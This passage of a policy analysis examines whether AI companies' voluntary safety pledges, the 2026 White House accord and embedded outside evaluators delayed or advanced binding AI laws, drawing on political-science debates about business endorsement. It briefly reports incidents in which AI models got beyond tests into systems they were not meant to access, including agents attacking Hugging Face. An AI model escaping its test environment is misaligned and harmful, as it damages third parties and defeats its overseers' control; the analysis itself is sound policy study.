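CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The timing is consistent with this, but only one of the six state bills it compares, California's S.B. 1047, has failed. Three are law, and Michigan and Massachusetts were still considering theirs in June 2026. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 before the governor vetoed it, so its failure is poor evidence of what a legislature will pass.

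The finding also fits Illinois poorly. Legislators there required outside audits, a duty that had been too strong for California about nine months earlier. Outside audits may have become industry practice by then, or at least acceptable to the industry. But if "industry practice" means whatever companies accept by the time a bill passes, it can't explain why the bill passed. A proper test would compare each bill with a record of what developers were doing before its introduction.

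Endorsement probably helped S.B. 53. If the large developers had fought it, as most of them fought S.B. 1047, Governor Newsom might well have vetoed it too. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already rebuilt it around Newsom's own report, and that alone may have been enough to win his signature.

Endorsement is much less likely to have delayed a stronger law in California. The companies' support for S.B. 53 could have done so only by diverting legislators from compulsory audits that they could otherwise have enacted, and Newsom had vetoed those the year before. Open opposition and that veto delayed the stronger law, S.B. 1047. It would have required developers to publish their safety plans from January 2025, a year earlier than they did, and its yearly audits would already have begun. OpenAI's support for federal rules contributed to the delay only as one argument among several.

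Illinois also passed its audit requirement after California and New York had both passed weaker laws. Based on Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, one would expect a modest measure to lower demand for a stricter one. But their participants were judging companies' voluntary programmes, and a weak law in another state may work differently because it gives legislators a tested text to add to. The sponsors of all three laws describe them this way in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, with New York building on California's law and Illinois adding the audits.

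In September 2026, the same three legislators asked developers for a voluntary pact on the pace of development, verified by outsiders. They stressed that it would not replace state or federal action. The legislators, who had just passed AI laws, evidently either don't see a voluntary promise as a threat to such laws or think the danger is too urgent to wait for one.

### Companies ask Congress for a law

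In June 2026, the day after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Sam Altman toured Capitol Hill with a plan that included mandatory review of models. Some companies hoped the order would strengthen their case for a national law. It doesn't seem to have helped their case with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Asked whether Congress could pass legislation that year, she told Semafor "It's June", and added that before the order "we were willing to talk".

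A voluntary scheme may have delayed a law here in a way that the economic models leave out. In those models, a promise satisfies the people who wanted a law. Cantwell sounds annoyed, and a senator who thinks the White House has bypassed her has less reason to negotiate. But the evidence is one remark to a reporter, and her other reason, the legislative calendar, would have been enough by itself.

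OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and within days Amodei and Musk also asked for more oversight. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, found this support encouraging. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), he names disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both large developers and safety advocates support, and expects that part of the debate to move quickly.

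Trump, by contrast, was suspicious of the industry's support for regulation. On 14 September he asked when anyone had ever seen business leaders call for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Industry endorsement can't speed up a federal law much when the president, who has to sign it, distrusts that endorsement.

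### The accord of 29 September 2026

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord had also signed the commitments of 2023. The exception was xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, in which the companies describe four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
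2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The part about models breaking into computer systems clearly comes from recent incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got beyond a test and into systems they were not supposed to access (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This supports the view that public alarm produces endorsements and bills at the same time, with neither causing the other.

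The pact's wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment notes that the companies "believe" each firm "should" have the four layers. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The pact uses "will" only near the end, where the signatories say that they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

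This reading is slightly too harsh, because the companies also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A company that had no auditor a year later would have broken that commitment. But it would face no penalty, and the accord doesn't specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. A company could comply by hiring an evaluator to spend a week on its cybersecurity controls or by hiring one to inspect everything for a year.

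In 2026 the companies wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In 2023 they had promised to keep their commitments until regulation arrived, which assumed that it would. Now they were saying only that it might make sense. Because the sentence gives no date, legislators can quote it to support either putting the four layers in a statute or waiting.

The accord can't have been the source of the audit duty in Illinois, which was already law. If anything, the accord's audit commitment was copied from that law. By September 2026 Illinois required frontier developers to have outside audits, and for a developer that had to hire an auditor anyway, agreeing to audits for the whole country cost much less than it would have in 2023.

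### Who used the accord as a reason to wait?

Warner, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act only that month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On 16 September, Warner told Reuters that safety protocols were the only thing Congress could get done quickly, and that it should finish them by the end of the year (*'I'm not a doomer'*). He thought the bill Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened.

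When Cruz blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, he objected to the board's power, the survival of state AI laws and the haste. He did not cite the accord, which would have been an odd reason to give while he was still trying to write a binding law of his own.

Johnson came closest to using the accord to justify waiting, as he praised it and committed to no legislation. But according to CBS News, he had already argued in mid-September, two weeks before the accord, that Congress needed more time and that the companies were responsible for safety. That same week, David Sacks told the companies to regulate themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, wanted to start by letting the private sector compete and grow.

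No member of Congress who supported a bill on 28 September seems to have stopped supporting it in October because of the accord. Such a change would be stronger evidence that the accord delayed legislation. Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, and in November Cruz hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV.

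AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported that Trump had promised to "never stifle" AI hours before the signing. A senator deciding in October whether to spend time on an AI bill had to consider that promise as well as the signing, and the promise was probably more discouraging.

### The election and the first deadlines

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Schumer's office promised an ambitious AI agenda for January. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills.

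The new Democratic majority can bring any bill to a vote in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats will need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat votes to override.

The accord might sway these Republicans, but few Democrats are likely to accept self-policing by companies they have just campaigned against. A Republican who is worried about AI but reluctant to defy the president could decide that the companies' promises are enough for now. If the accord delays a law in 2027, it will probably do so by persuading a handful of these Republicans not to support a bill.

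On 3 December, administration officials met all six signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) lists what they agreed, based on a White House statement.

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
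| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates improve on the accord itself, which had none, and on the 2023 commitments, which had no system for checking progress. On 1 January anyone can ask six companies for the names of their auditors. But the companies did not agree to publish the auditors' findings, the step Wang and colleagues thought most important.

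The steps are in a slightly strange order. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. An auditor hired in December could help write the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be assessing its own work. The first proper review will probably have to wait until later in 2027.

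The timing of the first deadline is weak evidence that the companies meant to forestall a law. The deadline falls at the end of the year, three days before the new Congress meets, and companies with that aim would choose to have their auditors in place when the hearings began. But the end of the year is a common deadline, and the administration helped to set this one.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and one of the signatories, was making self-policing harder to defend. On the day of the accord meeting, he answered questions at the Senate Banking Committee about his personal conduct. AP reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called Nvidia an example of why tech billionaires can't reliably police themselves. The matter was unrelated to AI safety tests, but a promise that depends on trust is less credible when the public stops trusting one of the people who made it.

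### Weighing the explanations

Changes in Washington since 2023 help to separate the possible causes.

| Period | President | Congress | Promises in force | Federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to January 2025 | Wanted a law | Republican House, Democratic Senate | 2023 commitments | Binding order, no statute |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | Opposed a law | Republican | 2023 commitments | End of the order, no statute |
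| October to December 2026 | Opposed a law | Republican | 2023 commitments and accord | No statute |
| From January 2027 | Opposed a law | Democratic | 2023 commitments and accord | Unknown |

A hostile president can't explain the lack of a law in the first period, since Biden was asking for one. In the other two periods, a hostile president and Republican majorities explain it quite well without any influence from the companies. The companies' promises are the only factor in the table that was present in all three periods, none of which produced a statute. This pattern would fit if the promises caused the delay, but it would fit equally well if Congress would not have passed an AI law in any of these years anyway. The stalled bill on children's safety makes the second explanation more likely.

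State laws also show that companies' promises can't by themselves prevent legislation, since the promises applied equally to every state and three states legislated anyway. The promises may still have more effect in Washington, because the companies made them to the White House and because national politicians hear more from national companies. Only three of the fifty states legislated, and some of the other 47 may have held back because the promises seemed good enough, but nobody has checked whether they did.

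The 2023 promises may have delayed binding regulation somewhat in 2023 and 2024, and the accord caused almost no delay in 2026. Party control and the president's opposition explain more of the delay since 2025 than endorsement does. But companies' endorsements also helped at least one state law pass.

Members of Schumer's working group and their staff could provide better evidence about 2023 and 2024. They know whether they recommended spending rather than legal duties partly because the companies had just made their promises. Drafts of the group's report might show that a duty was removed and why. Internal company documents would also help, as they did with Philip Morris, and some of the current investigations and lawsuits may eventually make them public.

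Votes in 2027 will be the best guide to whether the accord delays binding regulation. Several Republicans had backed AI bills before the signing, including Nathaniel Moran, whose bill would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, and Mike Lawler, whose bill covered tracking AI agents. If members like these voted against similar duties in 2027 and gave the accord as their reason, the case that it delayed regulation would become much stronger. An amendment that excused signatories from a legally required audit because they had already hired an auditor would be even stronger evidence. If instead a bill copied the accord's four layers and added penalties, the accord would have served as the basis for binding legislation.

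Warner's own target for a law was the end of 2026, and with Congress away until after the election, it could hardly have come sooner. If Congress enacts a law on 30 June 2027, the accord can have delayed it by at most six months, and by less if the new majority would have needed some of that time anyway. The corresponding limit for the 2023 promises is more than three years, so interviews about what senators were thinking then would be more useful than further argument about the accord.

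## Accepting a rival's proposal in 2026: outside evaluators and a slower pace

On 12 September, seventeen days before six companies signed the White House accord, Anthropic's chief executive made a more demanding proposal, part of which his main competitor accepted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

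Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
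3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies do the same.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei too. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports both replies.

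Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted one specific practice and the principle of a slower pace. Within about two months, outsiders could check what both companies had done about the practice against what they had promised. They had no way to check the pace, because Altman seems to have named no rate or date.

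### Two sets of terms for evaluators

Reuters reported in October that both companies at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later Reuters story, which NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

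On 14 October METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the terms it wanted from developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

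OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

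The table lists the main terms. The terms for OpenAI come mostly from the announcements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators | Evaluators with employee-like access |
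| Who came in | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo; others from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| For how long | Ongoing under the pledge | Four months for Apollo, in a first phase |
| Access to systems | Similar to that of internal risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment |
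| Access to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Who sets the questions | Apparently METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo tests four agreed claims; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, in two reports, with limits on what staff have told it |
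| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR may dispute a redaction in public | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge most clearly on access to staff. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, whereas an employee doesn't normally need permission to have a serious conversation with a colleague. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers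 worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report the gap. If it has no access to those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI declined to confirm.

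OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they hear informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September without mentioning a pilot. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, which requires much more. He took this as a sign of retreat, though he praised the choice of evaluators.

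OpenAI's programme goes further than Anthropic's in some ways. It brought in four organisations, and METR can run its own experiments on intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also lists source code among the materials it may provide. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it will sometimes share details after an internal review.

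METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic, which has three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

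Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator, and the regulator can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish. METR's team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

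METR had shown before Amodei's proposal that it was willing to contradict Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Some outside review therefore existed without the pledges, and the embedded teams extended it.

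### What a slower pace would need

Employees had raised the question of pace before Amodei did. On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Their signatures gave the statement something close to company support, especially at Anthropic, but did not commit any of the companies to a limit.

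For such a limit to work, companies would need a way to measure progress, a maximum rate or minimum wait, a way to verify that everyone complied, and a response if someone didn't.

METR published the most serious attempt to measure the acceleration on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration.

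Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement, in which he adds that this study was separate from the embedded team's work.

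The finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own call to slow down, because METR compared one year with the next and its data ended about six weeks after Amodei's essay. But the redactions would complicate any agreement on pace. If OpenAI is to slow down because Anthropic has, it needs to trust a figure for Anthropic's speed, and Anthropic has good reason not to show OpenAI the evidence.

METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle look at both sets of data and tell each company only whether the other was within the limit. It can't do this under the current terms at Anthropic, where even METR's other researchers have no access to the embedded team's work.

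### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) specified a waiting period for his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. During that time it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

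A fixed wait lengthens the development cycle by a larger percentage when development is faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and uses that model to help build the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait by 50%. If AI cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same waits lengthen it by 47% and 300%. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the company can keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

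A short wait would therefore change little now but would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, which is little time to discover that a model is dangerous and decide what to do about it.

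Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is a real change of pace if it happened as described, but outsiders cannot verify most of it.

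Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It concedes that one piece of evidence supports the company's account. In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The article also points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as improving capabilities and which counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could plausibly count as both.

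With access to records of who used a new model and for what, METR's embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic kept to the 14 days. In September, Amodei had described evaluators as the way to verify any commitment on pace. But nobody outside the company could penalise it for using the model on the tenth day, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

### Why companies can't easily agree to slow down

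A company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, so the obvious answer is for them all to slow down together. By June, Anthropic had already pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did too. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

Even companies willing to pause AI development together might break the law by agreeing to do so. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. A writer for Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on safety, whether or not the antitrust risk is real, and that policymakers could offer them clearer protection. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

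This sets a coordinated slowdown apart from other voluntary measures that might forestall a law. Companies can hire auditors or publish safety frameworks on their own, but they may have to ask the government's permission before agreeing on a pace. The legal uncertainty can also suit a company that doesn't want to slow down, because the company can support the principle, sincerely or not, and carry on as before while it waits for legal protection that may never come.

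Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The two governments did agree to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have published any terms for the dialogue by early December, whereas the disarmament negotiators of 1961 had finished their joint principles. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but mentioned no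 agreed limit or inspections.

### Did any of this affect a binding rule?

The exchange between Amodei and Altman sped up voluntary practice. METR's team was working inside Anthropic 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI had signed its agreements within 65 days. Altman might have arranged something similar without a rival's example, since OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack and had also signed the accord. But his promise of employee-like access gave critics a standard that the accord did not, and they used it against him in November.

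An effect on law is harder to find. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June, so the voluntary plan did not replace an earlier demand for legislation. He wrote in September that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time. A legislator could cite that sentence as a reason to wait, but none seems to have done so.

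His November essay asked for a good deal more than companies had agreed to do voluntarily. Mynavi News lists five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess risks before starting to train a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency, or a body it had authorised, would test models and audit developers.
- Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators.
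- They would observe the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.
- More capable models would have to meet stricter safety standards, and the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying one that failed.

Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Representative Trahan had published her plan for a federal floor 11 days before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have been its source. The essay could still make the floor easier to pass, because Trahan can now point to a large developer that accepts one.

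California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week that the company announced its outside evaluators. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The suit shows that a state can act against a company that is expanding voluntary oversight, though one case is little evidence of whether Congress will.

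By early December, neither the evaluators nor the talk of a slower pace had demonstrably sped up or delayed a binding rule. That could change once Congress starts work on an audit law in January. Legislators who want embedded evaluators now have two working sets of terms to copy, and they will have to choose whether a company can approve which employees an evaluator speaks to. OpenAI could reasonably ask them to wait for the results of its pilot. Apollo had given no starting date for its four months, but even if they began on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March 2027.

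## How to tell sincere agreement from strategic endorsement

When Sam Altman agreed in September 2026 that AI developers needed to pace the frontier, people outside OpenAI could not tell how sincerely he meant it. An endorsement is sincere if the company would rather have the rule than no rule, and strategic if the company would rather have no rule but expects to gain from being seen to agree. A company can sincerely endorse a safety rule for selfish reasons, such as expecting it to ruin a smaller rival.

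Political scientists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years, mostly over whether American employers wanted the welfare state.

### Did employers want the welfare state?

Business groups have often announced support for a social programme shortly before a legislature passed it. Peter Swenson argued in *Capitalists Against Markets* (2002) that many of these groups were sincere. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) summarises his argument that large firms already paying for pensions and other benefits wanted to hand the cost to the state, because their smaller competitors had no such costs.

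Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, argued that statements of support often came from employers who were adapting to something they could not stop. Suppose legislators are choosing between one compulsory audit a year and two, and a company lobbies successfully for one. The company may still have preferred no audits at all, so judging its influence requires knowing why legislators were no longer considering that option.

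Hacker and Pierson accept that employers sometimes want a reform. Their clearest example is workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation, because lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable. Employers can also come to like a law they once opposed, either because they reorganise around it or because the companies it hurts go out of business. Support several years after a law passed is therefore poor evidence that companies wanted it at the time.

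*Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi, 2006) proposed looking at when each group joined the debate. Protagonists propose a reform, consenters accept it at a later stage, and antagonists oppose it throughout. Consent is weak evidence of what a group originally wanted, because the group may only fear how voters would react to a refusal. Korpi applied this approach to Isabela Mares's study of France and Germany, which other scholars had cited as evidence that employers took the initiative. Mares had concluded that employers were not "agenda setters", with one exception in Germany in the 1880s.

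Korpi's method works less well when a company proposes a rule in order to block a stricter one, because the company would look like a protagonist.

### What the manufacturers wanted in 1965

The dispute is sharpest over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65. The NAM campaigned against it for years, and in September 1964 was still telling its staff around the country to get businesses to write to Congress in opposition.

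Then the Democrats won the 1964 election by a landslide. On 24 November the NAM told a meeting of large companies that it could count on only two members of the House committee handling the Medicare bill to vote against it. The NAM decided to support an alternative from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, for voluntary insurance that would also cover doctor visits. The NAM reasoned that if Medicare was inevitable, companies could at least argue for paying for it separately from social security.

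In February 1965 M. E. Feary of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) wrote to Congressman John Byrnes, listing five features of the congressman's plan that industry could strongly support. Swenson took the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted in favour of Medicare. Broockman noticed that all five features were improvements on President Johnson's plan, and that Feary never compared Byrnes's plan with having no programme. He points out that a patient who asks a dentist for a less painful root canal does not necessarily want a root canal. The NAM was also still urging its members to oppose Medicare.

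Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that business support for moderate health reforms was "genuine, not strategic". He argued that business was deeply divided and that scholars had wrongly treated the official positions of national associations as its opinion. Some large companies stood to gain from Medicare, and his sources include a July 1964 union document on what the three big carmakers might save. He also objected that Feary was not giving the NAM's official position, and Feary did write "I personally believe" in the letter.

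Both scholars can be right because they are partly discussing different groups. Broockman's evidence about the NAM is strong because it includes minutes of a private meeting held just after the election. But the NAM's position doesn't show what a carmaker wanted. The same problem arises when a trade association lobbies against an AI bill that one of its members has praised.

Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences, and repeated this advice in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*. He gives several reasons a group might misstate its preferences. It may support a measure to limit the damage, as drug companies appear to have done when they backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in return for concessions. It may want access to the negotiations. It may also pretend to oppose a bill it likes because it hopes to get a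 better one.

Medicare also shows how a strategic endorsement can fail. In 1960 business groups and the American Medical Association (AMA) backed a modest programme of medical aid for the poor, hoping to forestall Medicare. Congress passed it, then passed Medicare five years later. The programme probably caused little of that delay, because Medicare's supporters lacked the votes in the House until the 1964 election.

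In March 1965 the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, surprised everyone by combining Johnson's hospital insurance with two smaller programmes that Medicare's opponents had proposed as replacements: Byrnes's voluntary insurance and an AMA plan for the poor. The resulting law went further than anyone had imagined in 1964.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that an insincere company would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can send one. It can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish it for breaking.

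Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them. The difference also matters for companies. Paying for an auditor may signal that a company was serious last year, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping the auditor next year.

Suppose a company secretly prefers no law, and a delay of a few years is worth 200 to it. If it can get the delay by signing a pledge that costs 10, it gains 190, so it signs. A company that sincerely wants the law may also spend 10 to show its support. If both would sign, someone who thought the company had a 50% chance of being sincere should still think so after it signs.

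A higher price for the pledge would deter the insincere company only if it exceeded 200. The sincere company might also refuse to pay that much, and then the price would not help us tell the two companies apart.

A fixed start date works better because it removes the gain from delay. Suppose the company must instead endorse a bill whose duties begin on 1 January 2028, with no clause allowing postponement. If the bill passes, the insincere company loses the 200 it hoped to gain, while the sincere company gives up nothing because it wanted the rule anyway. The date can therefore separate the two companies without costing the sincere one any money.

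But the date does this only if the company's support might help the bill pass. Suppose the insincere company gains publicity worth 30 from endorsing the bill and spends 10 in staff time to do so.

| Rise in the bill's chance of passing | Expected loss from the law | Net result for the insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | +20 |
| 5 points | 10 | +10 |
| 10 points | 20 | 0 |
| 20 points | 40 | −20 |

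If the bill has no chance of passing, the company gains 20 by endorsing it, however strict the bill is. The endorsement is a costly signal only if it would raise the chance of passage by more than 10 percentage points.

### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

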